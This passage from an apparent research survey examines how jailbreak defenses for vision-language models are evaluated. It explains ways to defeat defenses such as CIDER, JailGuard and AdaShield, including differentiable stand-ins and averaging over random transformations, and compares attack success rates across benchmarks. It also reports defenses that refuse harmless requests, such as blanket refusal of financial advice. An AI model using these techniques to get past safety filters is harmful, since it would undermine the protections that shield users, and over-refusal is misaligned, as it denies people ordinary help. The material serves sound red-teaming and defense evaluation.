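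Comparing attack families can mislead similarly. If a typographic attack beats a gradient attack that is limited to small changes per pixel, gradient masking is one explanation, but the typographic attack was also allowed to change the image far more.

### Repairing the gradient

The main repair for a shattered gradient is a differentiable stand-in. The attacker runs the real system forward and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. A denoiser g, for instance, returns an image close to the one it received. If f is the rest of the system, the attacker can treat g as if it made no change at all:

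gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at each step but often good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward calculation had to use the real component. When they used the stand-in in both directions, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

For random defenses, the repair is to average. At each step, the attacker draws several random versions t of the defense's transformation, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. This works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

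∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

JailGuard relies on attack images being fragile, and averaging can remove that fragility. If an image produces the same harmful answer after every flip and rotation, the answers to the altered copies may not differ enough to trigger the detector.

Attacks on diffusion defenses often need both averaging and a stand-in for the exact gradient. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffCAP, which adds random noise until the image's vector stops changing much from one step to the next, then denoises the image. The defense therefore combines randomness, a stopping decision and a long chain of steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes an adaptive attack on a related defense. The attack combines averaging with a stand-in because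 exact gradients through the denoiser take a lot of time and memory. But according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers have broken DiffPure, the best-known image purifier, by computing exact gradients through the whole denoising chain one segment at a time to save memory.

The table applies these repairs to the defenses above. The last column lists attacks testers could try, whether or not they have been shown to work.

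| Component | What interrupts the gradient | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Random changes, written answers, threshold | Average over the changes and aim for the same answer on every copy |
| CIDER | Denoising chain, threshold | Use a stand-in for the denoiser and penalize the drop in similarity |
| ECSO | Yes-or-no self-check, caption | Use the probability of "no" for the self-check; the caption has no close stand-in |
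| AdaShield | Nothing, if the instruction is fixed | Run the attack with the instruction in place |
| Guard model | Block-or-allow verdict | Use the probability of "safe" |
| Image tokenizer | Choice of one visual code per region | Train a smooth approximation of the choice |

### An image tokenizer as a test case

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tried the last of these repairs on Chameleon, an open model that converts each image into 1,024 discrete tokens. They trained a small network, called a tokenizer shortcut, as a differentiable approximation of the tokenizer. One version outputs the vectors that the language model would have received. The other approximates choosing one visual code by outputting weights over all of them.

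The researchers optimized a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests. The two versions succeeded on 70% and 71% of the requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The team measured these rates with the images still passing through the shortcut, so they apply to a modified model. With the real tokenizer back in place, success fell to 0% for the first version and 47.5% for the second. The 47.5% is the relevant figure for Chameleon itself.

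Even that figure depended on the temperature setting, which controls how evenly the second version spreads its weighting over the codes. At a temperature of 6, the attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests through the real tokenizer, but at 1 or 10 it never succeeded. An evaluator who had tried only 1 and 10 could easily have concluded that discrete tokens block gradient attacks.

The researchers also optimized new images against a version of Chameleon trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Even with the shortcut, these images succeeded on only 4% of requests for the first version and 0% for the second. Rando and colleagues concluded that a defense trained only on text attacks could also protect against images, but later results on text models weaken that conclusion.

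### When to change the attack instead

Repairing the gradient makes sense when the evaluator has the model's weights and the step that blocks gradients has a close differentiable approximation. It is also necessary when the claim being tested is specifically that a defense resists optimized images, because a successful typographic attack would show that the system is unsafe but would not refute that claim.

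When a system is closed, or includes a step such as captioning that has no good differentiable substitute, evaluators are better off using search-based, typographic or compositional attacks. Most of these need only the system's outputs, so they can be run whether or not its internal steps are differentiable.

Which attack family to choose depends on what the defense detects. CIDER detects traces of optimization, which a picture of written words does not contain. Xu and colleagues say its effectiveness against other kinds of attack is uncertain, and Wang and colleagues argue that purifiers in general do poorly when the harmful content is something the model can read. AdaShield's instruction tells the model to look for harmful words and objects, which an optimized image need not contain. ECSO tends to expose plain typographic attacks. In an example from Gou and colleagues, the caption copies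 out the harmful phrase from the picture, and the model then refuses it as text. A compositional attack whose parts still look harmless in a caption would be a harder test.

Switching to a different attack family is not enough if the new attack is static, because a low ASR on stored images can be as misleading as a low ASR from a gradient attack on a defense that masks gradients. The new attack should at least use feedback from the defended system, and preferably be designed by someone who knows how the defense works.

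### Evidence from twelve text defenses

In the largest test of this argument, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 text defenses, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as an email, diverts the model from its task.

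The team used four types of attack. Gradient attacks replaced tokens in the text. Reinforcement learning attacks trained a language model to propose inputs that scored well. Search attacks used a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. Human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team ran only one or two attacks that seemed likely to work against each defense, and used gradients only against RPO. The results can show that a defense is weak, but they cannot rank the attack types or show how much running all four against every defense would have added.

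The reinforcement learning attack had a success rate of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. The gradient attack reached 96% against RPO, so changing the attack gained little. This is expected because RPO, like AdaShield, adds an instruction to the prompt and leaves the gradients intact. The success rate was lower, at 71%, against PIGuard, a filter that screens for prompt injection, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%.

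The 100% against Circuit Breakers is far higher than the 0% and 4% for optimized images, though the two studies used different models and requests, so the difference in attacks may not account for the whole gap. Circuit Breakers has no obvious step that would mask gradients. The images may have failed because the attack optimized for an agreeing opening phrase, which is a poor target when the defense acts on what comes after it. Whatever the reason, the low figures for images were weak evidence that the defense was robust.

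The reinforcement learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers needed the probability the model assigned to the target text, which they used as part of their scores. Many commercial services do not reveal this probability. An evaluator who sees only the outputs would have to score them some other way and might get lower success rates.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defenses that use instructions to keep a model on the user's task. Stored attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Neither attack used gradients, so gradients can't explain the difference. The search could adapt, but it could also make up to 800 queries per scenario, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of effort.

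The MELON defense runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time using feedback from the defended system, without any information about MELON. After the researchers gave it a full description of the defense, it found inputs that made the model act differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

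On a selected subset of 29 scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively in 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, whereas the search ran only once on each. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may come from having many people try different ideas, which also supports using several attacks.

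### Adaptive tests of image defenses

There is much less work of this kind on image defenses. As of June 2026, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found no published adaptive attack that breaks CoDefend, a diffusion-based defense for multimodal models. CoDefend may be strong, or nobody may have tried very hard to break it.

The best result for a defense comes from *E²AT* (2025), which trains a model on adversarial images and text together. Its developers assumed an attacker who knows the defense and ran three attacks on a version of LLaVA. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 2% for BAP, which optimizes the image and text in turn, from 98% to 8% for a gradient attack on the text, and from 100% to 8% for AutoDAN, which searches over text prompts. These results are some evidence that the defense works, particularly since Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training did not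 cause gradient masking. But the developers tested their own defense and used only existing attacks. An attack designed specifically for E²AT by an outside team would be a stronger test.

Attacks on commercial systems have been more successful. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) targeted models with several protections, including safety training, system prompts and content filters. They combined three methods: hiding the harmful instruction inside another task, using repetition to get past input and output filters, and adding images optimized on one vision encoder. The combination succeeded 58.5% of the time overall and 52.8% on leading commercial models. They also report that their images transferred broadly to other models, while those of Schaeffer and colleagues, which were optimized against whole models, did not.

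Most search-based attacks revise the image and text but keep the same strategy and attacker model throughout. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) update the strategy and the model too. A language model critiques groups of attempts and rewrites the strategy, and the success rates then serve as a reward for updating the attacker model's weights. The attack succeeded on 81.0% of requests against GPT-4o and 78.9% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, up to 24 percentage points more than the strongest attack that revised only the inputs. Developers of commercial systems rarely disclose every layer of protection, so results like these measure the whole system and cannot show which defense failed.

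## How tests with one kind of attack overstated defenses

Developers usually test a new defense on the attacks they built it to stop. This is a reasonable start, but readers can easily mistake the result for a measure of how safe the defended model is. A defense can look stronger than it is if the test leaves out whole families of attacks or uses only attacks that nobody adapted to the defense. It can also look stronger if it stops attacks by refusing a large share of all requests, including harmless ones.

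### What the original papers tested

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on 160 HarmBench requests, each paired with five Visual-Adv images. CIDER reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. To see whether CIDER generalized, they also tested it against ImgJP, which succeeded at most 4% of the time on four models. But ImgJP, like Visual-Adv, optimizes the image with gradients. They excluded typographic attacks because software that reads text in images can detect them.

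Wang and colleagues made the opposite choice with AdaShield. They tested it against FigStep and the images from MM-SafetyBench, and argued that purifiers and adversarial training already worked against optimized images. The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, cut FigStep's success rate from 85% to 0% on the model CogVLM and from 70% to 10% on LLaVA-1.5. Both papers acknowledge their limits, but each relied on other people's defenses for the family of attacks it skipped, and neither tested a combination that would cover both families.

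Zhang and colleagues made a broader claim by calling JailGuard a universal detector. Their dataset has 11,000 inputs covering 15 types of attack on text and images, and JailGuard classified 82.9% of the image inputs correctly. That figure includes harmless inputs as well as attacks, so it is not an attack success rate. They also tuned JailGuard's settings on the same 15 types and warned that it might fail on others. When Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard on CIDER's test set, it detected 94% of attacks with GPT-4V as the underlying model but only 32% with InstructBLIP. They attributed the difference to JailGuard's reliance on the underlying model's safety training.

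ECSO relies on the underlying model too. Gou and colleagues observed that image features can bypass a model's refusals even though the model can still recognize an unsafe answer.

VLGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe image-text examples for fine-tuning a model. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) reproduce its original results in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*. On LLaVA-1.5, FigStep's success rate fell from 90.4% to 0%, and the success rate on VLGuard's own test of harmful requests about safe images fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. Guo and colleagues group VLGuard with ECSO and AdaShield as defenses that reached near-perfect scores on the usual benchmarks. None of the four datasets in their own study contains optimized images.

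### Six attacks on six older models

*MMJ-Bench*, released in 2024 and published in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, was an early attempt to compare attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Two of CIDER's developers worked on it. The team ran six attacks on six open models, all now old, using 200 text requests from HarmBench. FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES put readable content in the image, while Visual-Adv, ImgJP and AttackVLM optimize the image itself. AttackVLM does not need the model's weights because it estimates the gradient by querying the model many times. Visual-Adv ran at three perturbation limits, so there were eight attack settings.

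The table gives success rates with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows the best of the five settings that optimize the image.

| Model | Plain request with blank image | FigStep | Best optimized image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60.0% | 84.0% | 64.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 6.5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 20.0% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 71.5% | 19.5% | 62.5% |
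| MiniGPT-4 13B | 74.0% | 22.0% | 73.5% |

The clearest case is Qwen-VL, which would have ranked as the safest of the six models if tested only with optimized images and as the least safe if tested only with FigStep. The gap is smaller but still large with HarmBench's classifier as the judge (13% for the best optimized image and 42% for FigStep). The two MiniGPT-4 models show the opposite pattern. FigStep did poorly on them because the models misunderstood the task and replied that they could not generate images.

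These numbers are weaker evidence about gradient attacks than they appear. The team tested Qwen-VL with Visual-Adv images computed on MiniGPT-4 and ImgJP images computed on three models from the MiniGPT family. The low figures for Qwen-VL therefore mainly show that the images did not transfer to it. AttackVLM queried Qwen-VL directly and succeeded only 7% of the time, but an attacker with the model's weights could compute exact gradients and might do much better.

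The blank-image column is another reason for caution. On both MiniGPT-4 models, a plain request with a blank image worked better than any of the attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the best optimized image added less than five percentage points to the blank-image result. Optimized images made a large difference only on InstructBLIP.

*MMJ-Bench* tested each defense only on the kind of attack used in its original paper. It ran CIDER only on Visual-Adv and ImgJP, and AdaShield only on the three attacks that put readable content in the image. Both did well on these attacks. By the HarmBench classifier, the average attack success rate was 2.7% to 12.0% with CIDER, depending on the attack setting, and 0.9% to 2.8% with AdaShield-A. CIDER's results on InstructBLIP are the most convincing because the optimized images had a real effect on that model. CIDER cut their success rates from 38–48% to 5% or less.

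These tests don't show how well CIDER works against FigStep, or how well AdaShield works against an optimized image. JailGuard and VLGuard were tested in all eight settings. JailGuard was the weakest of the four defenses overall, with average success rates between 11.7% and 26.5%.

### Four attacks on a defended GPT-4o

*OmniSafeBench-MM*, released in December 2025, tested several of these defenses outside their original scope. Its requests cover 50 kinds of harm in nine domains, phrased as questions, commands or statements. Language models wrote the requests, and an image generator drew a picture for each one from its key words. The benchmark scores every answer for harmfulness (H, from 1 to 10), how well it fulfills the request (A, from 1 to 5) and level of detail (D, from 1 to 5). An attack succeeds if:

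H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3

Under this rule, a harmful but vague answer counts as a failed attack. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those in *MMJ-Bench*.

The attacks that worked best again differed widely between undefended models. On DeepSeek-VL2, FigStep succeeded 44.5% of the time and MML, which hides the request by transforming it, only 0.3%. On Gemma 3, FigStep succeeded 28.3% of the time and MML 54.7%. Success rates also varied among gradient-based attacks. On MiniGPT-4, JPS succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% and 15.4% for Visual-Adv and ImgJP, the two attacks in CIDER's original tests.

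The defense tests used GPT-4o and four attacks that need only black-box access. The table shows attack success rates for the defenses discussed here. AdaShield-S is the version of AdaShield with one fixed instruction.

| Attack | No defense | CIDER | JailGuard | ECSO | AdaShield-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | 23.00% | 3.20% | 3.13% | 13.20% | 9.07% |
| FigStep | 9.67% | 9.20% | 9.13% | 8.27% | 1.27% |
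| HIMRD | 12.87% | 10.13% | 10.07% | 5.67% | 1.40% |
| MML | 56.60% | 55.47% | 56.13% | 27.47% | 37.93% |

The CIDER defense cut the success rate of the CS-DJ attack by 86% but left that of the MML attack almost unchanged, and the JailGuard defense showed the same pattern. An evaluator who tested only with CS-DJ would have concluded that both defenses work very well. MML was also the strongest attack on the undefended model, so a defense against it would have been the most useful.

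Xu and colleagues claimed only that CIDER stops optimized images, so the MML result does not contradict them. The result is harder to reconcile with the description of JailGuard as universal. Bias against JailGuard probably doesn't explain the result, because Xiaojun Jia, who led *OmniSafeBench-MM*, helped develop JailGuard.

CIDER's success against CS-DJ is more surprising, because CS-DJ combines several pictures and does not optimize pixels. CIDER may detect a feature that these composite images share with optimized ones, or it may just block many crowded images. The defense results cover only attack inputs, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

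The other two defenses also worked better against one attack than the other. AdaShield-S stopped nearly all FigStep attacks, one of the types its developers had tested, but MML still succeeded 38% of the time. MML disguises the harmful text that AdaShield-S's instruction tells the model to look for. ECSO halved MML's success rate but hardly affected FigStep, even though captioning an image should expose the words written in it. ECSO's self-check, which comes before the captioning, may have passed most of the FigStep answers.

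Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same weakness with a different measure. They ran six attacks on three open models and calculated the AUROC of each detector, which is the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random safe input:

AUROC = P(score of attack > score of safe input)

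A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. Against MML, CIDER scored between 0.15 and 0.24 and JailGuard between 0.23 and 0.40, so both usually gave the attack a lower suspicion score than a safe input. CIDER also scored below 0.5 against Visual-Adv on two of the three models, although Xu and colleagues had reported that it detected about 80% of those attacks.

The choice of safe inputs may explain this conflict. Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, but they paired those images with unrelated harmful requests. In normal use, people ask about the picture they send, so the text and image start out similar, and denoising can reduce that similarity much as it does in an attack. Liang and colleagues were comparing CIDER with their own detector, so an independent replication would be useful.

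### A defense that worked across families

VLGuard did much better outside its original tests. In *MMJ-Bench*, fine-tuning on VLGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero on both LLaVA models in all eight attack settings, and to between 0.5% and 5% on the smaller MiniGPT-4. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, it cut the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 15.5% to 0% for FigStep and from 20.2% to 1.2% for HIMRD. Guo and colleagues also found that VLGuard and AdaShield generalized well to jailbreak datasets that their developers had not used.

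A defense may work against more kinds of attack than it was originally tested on. Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples can restore a model's general tendency to refuse, which may then carry over to other attacks. It did not always carry over well. On Qwen-VL, FigStep's success rate fell only from 42% to 33% after fine-tuning.

The zeros on LLaVA mainly show that the models had learned from fine-tuning to refuse the plain request. On the undefended LLaVA models, optimized images had worked about as well as a blank one, according to the HarmBench classifier. The zeros don't show how the fine-tuned models would respond to an image optimized against their new weights, because *MMJ-Bench* created its attack inputs before applying the defenses. Its Visual-Adv and ImgJP images were static attacks computed on other models.

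The smaller MiniGPT-4 is a slightly better test because it was one of the models the team used to compute the ImgJP image. Fine-tuning cut that attack's success rate from 51% to 3%. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training, whatever its content, can gradually remove the effect of an image computed on earlier weights, so some of the drop may have come from the change in weights rather than better safety. A stronger test would compute new images on the fine-tuned model, which is straightforward because VLGuard doesn't interrupt the gradient.

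The MML result on LLaVA-1.5 is even weaker evidence about VLGuard. Fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate from 0.67% to 1.13%, a change too small to support the suggestion in *OmniSafeBench-MM* that fine-tuning may have created a new weakness. LLaVA-1.5 probably cannot follow MML's instructions well enough for the attack to work, so the test cannot show whether VLGuard would stop MML on a more capable model.

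Liang and colleagues describe their detector as able to catch unseen attacks, meaning attacks they did not train it on, and it scored at least 0.88 on all six. "Unseen" does not imply that the attacker knew about the detector and tried to get around it, which would be a much harder test.

Attackers can also plan for a kind of defense without adapting to each system. Yang and colleagues did not tune their Multi-Faceted Attack for any of the defended models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Llama 4. They report that it succeeded 52.8% of the time on commercial models, outperforming the next-best attack by 34%. Testing with only the next-best attack would have made the same safeguards look considerably stronger.

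### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% but is useless, so evaluators also need to know how a defense handles harmless requests. *MMJ-Bench* tested this with MM-Vet, which measures ordinary skills such as recognizing objects, reading text and doing math. The table shows scores out of 100, with a dash where the team did not test VLGuard.

| Model | No defense | JailGuard | CIDER | VLGuard | AdaShield-A |
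|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | – | 29.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 19.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 | – | 24.7 |

JailGuard and CIDER lowered every model's score, sometimes by half or more, probably because they blocked many ordinary questions as attacks. That explanation fits the concern about CIDER's threshold. VLGuard had little effect, perhaps partly because the team had added 5,000 ordinary examples to its training data. *MMJ-Bench* describes AdaShield-A's effect as minimal to positive, which is true for most of the models, but LLaVA-1.5 lost half its score.

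AdaShield's original paper has a more extreme case. AdaShield-S reduced the success rates of both attacks on MiniGPT-v2 to 0%, but it also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 14.8 to 1.4, making the model nearly useless. Even without the defense, FigStep rarely drew harmful answers. Its reported success rate of 95.7% came from a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but a second check by GPT found harmful answers to only 3.3% of the FigStep requests.

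MM-Vet can also miss refusals on sensitive topics, because most of its questions are about everyday pictures. Guo and colleagues tested harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak data. They asked models to describe safe images from VLGuard and, separately, to answer MM-SafetyBench questions that the benchmark's creators had rewritten to remove the harmful content. Models defended with VLGuard or AdaShield refused both kinds of request at high rates. Some of the rewritten questions made no sense without their original image, so Guo and colleagues relied on how much each defense changed the refusal rate.

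VLGuard's good MM-Vet scores are compatible with its high refusal rates in these tests, because a model can answer questions about street signs normally and still refuse a safe question that resembles its safety training examples. Guo and colleagues found that a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard gave noticeably less helpful answers than the original to safe questions from VLGuard's own dataset.

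One prompt in AdaShield-A's pool, for example, covers financial advice and tells the model to begin with an apology and refuse to make any suggestion. This works well on a test set that treats financial advice as harmful. But a person with an ordinary question about savings would get the same refusal if AdaShield-A matched the question to that prompt.

A response can even contain a refusal phrase and still fully answer the request. Guo and colleagues told three models to answer each request and then add "I'm sorry". FigStep's success rate fell almost to zero under a judge that searches for refusal phrases, although the instruction did not ask the models to withhold anything. On MM-Vet, the same judge counted nearly all answers as refusals, while the accuracy of the newest model, InternVL2, dropped only slightly.

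### Finding out why a result is too low

Each cause of overstatement needs a different check. An evaluator can find gaps in coverage by running other attack families on the same requests and the same defended system. The evaluator can check whether the attacks were out of date by repeating the optimization or search with the defense in place. The evaluator can measure blanket refusal by sending harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in topic and format, as well as ordinary requests like those in MM-Vet.

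Adding more attack families does not reveal blanket refusal, because a model that refuses almost everything will do well against all of them. A simple calculation can help. Suppose a defense refuses a share r of all requests at random, without recognizing which ones are harmful. If the ASR without the defense is a, the expected ASR with it is:

a × (1 − r)

If a defense refused half of all requests at random, an undefended ASR of 60% would fall to 30%, so a measured ASR of about 30% would not be evidence that the defense can recognize attacks. For AdaShield-S on MiniGPT-v2, the fall in the MM-Vet score suggests a refusal rate r of about 0.9, if refusals caused the whole loss. Random refusal at that rate would have cut FigStep's reported success rate from 95.7% to about 9%, so most of the drop to 0% could have happened without any ability to recognize attacks.

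## What the public benchmarks leave untested

A benchmark can be treated as a grid with one cell for each combination of attack, defense and model. A cell is filled if the developers ran that combination and published the result. An empty cell is not evidence for or against a defense, but it is easy to miss because papers tend to emphasize how many attacks and defenses they include rather than how many combinations were tested. For example, CIDER's weakness against MML became visible only when other researchers tested that combination, which was missing from CIDER's original paper.

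### Seven benchmarks compared

The two oldest benchmarks here are fixed collections of inputs. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 image-text pairs covering 13 kinds of harm. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a larger one, JailBreakV-28K. They attacked eight language models to generate 89,940 text jailbreaks and kept 5,000 that worked on the most models. They paired each one separately with a blank image, random noise, a natural photograph and a generated picture related to the request, which made 20,000 cases. The other 8,000 come from FigStep and query-relevant images.

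Luo and colleagues found that the text jailbreaks worked whether they were paired with a blank image, noise or a random photograph. About 71% of the cases in this image benchmark therefore mainly test how well a model resists text jailbreaks.

The paper that introduced the *IDEATOR* attack also introduced VLJailbreakBench, a set of 3,654 image-text pairs. The attack generated these pairs while searching against LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o mini. The paper kept pairs that had worked on those models, then tested them on 11 models. *MMJ-Bench* and *OmniSafeBench-MM* include defenses in their comparisons.

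The two newest benchmarks are *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) and *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026). *OpenRT* provides software that implements 37 attacks, most of them on text. *MMJailBench* keeps each harmful request fixed and systematically varies the wording and picture around it.

| Benchmark | Attack families | Inputs | Added defenses | Turns | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
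| MM-SafetyBench | Typographic | Static | 1 | One | 12, from 2024 or earlier |
| JailBreakV-28K | Text jailbreaks, typographic | Static | None | One | 10 open models, from 2024 or earlier |
| VLJailbreakBench | Search-based | Static, saved from searches on two models | None | One | 11, up to February 2025 |
| *MMJ-Bench* | Gradient, typographic | Mostly static, but AttackVLM queries the target | 4 | One | 6 open models, from 2024 or earlier |
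| *OmniSafeBench-MM* | All four | Static and search-based | 15 | One | 18, up to 2025 |
| *OpenRT* | All four, but no results for gradient attacks | Static and search-based | None | One for images, several for some text attacks | 10 multimodal models from 2025 |
| *MMJailBench* | Typographic, plus fixed rewordings and context pictures | Static | None | One | 16, up to early 2026 |

The defense column counts only defenses that the developers added, not the safeguards built into commercial models. None of the seven benchmarks includes an attack designed against a particular defense, so none tests adaptive attacks in the strict sense. The search-based attacks use feedback, but they follow the same procedure whatever the target.

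### Counting the filled cells

*MMJ-Bench* has six attacks and four defenses, or 24 possible pairs. The team published results for only 17 of them, because it tested CIDER against two attacks and AdaShield against three. Across its six models, the benchmark covers 90 of 144 combinations of attack, defense and model, because the team also fine-tuned only four of the models on VLGuard.

The gap is wider in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. Its 13 attacks and 15 defenses make 195 possible pairs, but its defense tables cover only four attacks:

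- 13 defenses on GPT-4o × 4 attacks = 52 pairs
- 2 defenses on LLaVA-1.5 × 4 attacks = 8 pairs

That is 60 attack-defense pairs, or 31% of the grid. A chart in the appendix pools defense results from three models, but it also covers four attacks, so it does not raise the count. The appendix also lists 17 attacks and 16 defenses as implemented, which would lower the share to 22%.

The benchmark tested only four attacks against added defenses, all of them black-box: FigStep, which is typographic, and CS-DJ, MML and HIMRD, which are compositional. It ran SI-Attack, JOOD, HADES and query-relevant images on many models, but never against an added defense. It ran the five gradient attacks only on MiniGPT-4, a model from 2023, also without a defense. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence on whether any of its 15 defenses stops an optimized image, even though CIDER was designed to do that.

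Some pairs cannot be tested on certain models. Nobody outside OpenAI can compute gradients on GPT-4o, and a fine-tuning defense such as VLGuard needs access to the weights. But an evaluator could in principle run all 195 pairs on one open model. If that would take too much computing time, the results table should at least distinguish pairs that were impossible to test from those that nobody ran.

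The models in the defense tables are also old. GPT-4o is from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. The same paper tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only without added defenses.

### Thirty-five attacks on ten models

*OpenRT*, from January 2026, covers many more attacks but adds no defenses. It implements 37 attacks and reports results for all but the two gradient attacks, one on text and one on images. Of the attacks with results, 26 use only text and nine use images. The team ran them on HarmBench's standard text requests against ten multimodal models, all from 2025.

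The table shows the attack success rates (in percent) of the nine image attacks on five of those models.

| Attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Query-relevant images | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| HADES | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 22.5 |
| IDEATOR | 73.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 | 80.0 | 94.5 |
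| SI-Attack | 45.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| JOOD | 62.5 | 65.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 | 69.5 |
| MML | 68.0 | 4.5 | 75.0 | 40.5 | 58.0 |
| CS-DJ | 21.5 | 15.0 | 23.5 | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| HIMRD | 35.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

The older benchmarks relied most on FigStep, query-relevant images and HADES to test harmful content in pictures. None of these attacks succeeded on more than 2% of requests against GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. But MML succeeded on 75% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, and JOOD on 65% against GPT-5.2, so an evaluator who used only the first three attacks would have wrongly concluded that both models were almost immune to image attacks.

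No single image attack could replace the others. MML, the strongest on Claude Haiku 4.5, reached only 4.5% on GPT-5.2. MML was the strongest image attack on five of the ten models, IDEATOR on four and JOOD on one.

The choice of attack also affects how much a model seems to have improved. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, MML's success rate fell from 68% to 4.5% and SI-Attack's from 45% to 3%, but JOOD's rose slightly, from 62.5% to 65%. A benchmark with only MML would have made the problem look nearly solved, even though JOOD still succeeded most of the time.

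Averaging hides how vulnerable a model is to the strongest attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest mean ASR of any model in the study, 13.44% over all 35 attacks, partly because 11 of them never worked on it. Adding more outdated attacks would lower the mean further without making the model any safer. The most successful attack on this model was MML at 75%, just above the best text attack, EvoSynth, at 74%. On GPT-5.2, EvoSynth reached 99%, well ahead of every image attack.

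There are several reasons to be cautious about *OpenRT*'s results. Some of its developers also built EvoSynth and IDEATOR, and they may have configured their own attacks better than other people's. The study classes HADES as black-box, so it probably ran the attack without its gradient step, which would make the low figures for HADES incomplete. Against GPT-5.2, JOOD and CS-DJ used almost identical prompts for every request. A developer could block those prompts with a simple filter, which would lower the success rate even if the underlying weakness remained.

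Results from one benchmark cannot reliably fill another's empty cells. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, MML had a success rate of 50.7% in *OmniSafeBench-MM* and 98% in *OpenRT*. SI-Attack's rates were 16.7% and 82.5%, which made it one of the weakest image attacks in the first study and the third strongest in the second. FigStep's were much closer, at 15.8% and 12%. The two studies used different requests, scoring rules and attack settings, any of which could explain the differences.

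### Changing one factor at a time

Most attacks change several things about a request at once, so their success rates don't show which change mattered. FigStep, for example, puts the request in an image and also phrases it as a list.

*MMJailBench*, from August 2026, separates such changes with a factorial design, in which every option for one factor appears with every option for the others. It has four factors:

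- **Behavior:** 272 harmful requests in nine domains.
- **Wording:** an academic analysis, a system role, a story, code, a structured form to complete, or a discussion with a supposed safety purpose.
- **Picture:** a dangerous scene, a work scenario, a person in a professional role, an identity credential or an authorization document.
- **Carrier:** the instruction appears either as ordinary text or as writing in an image.

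The number of cases is the product of the four:

272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320

To compare two wordings, such as the story and the system role, the researchers can take the 2,720 cases with each wording and subtract one success rate from the other:

effect of wording = ASR(story) − ASR(system role)

The two groups contain the same behaviors, pictures and carriers, so the difference comes from the wording, apart from random variation in the answers.

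The team ran all the cases on 16 models, and the share that succeeded ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. Success rates differed by more than 40 percentage points between the most and least effective wordings. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, the system role never worked, while the structured form succeeded in 32% of cases.

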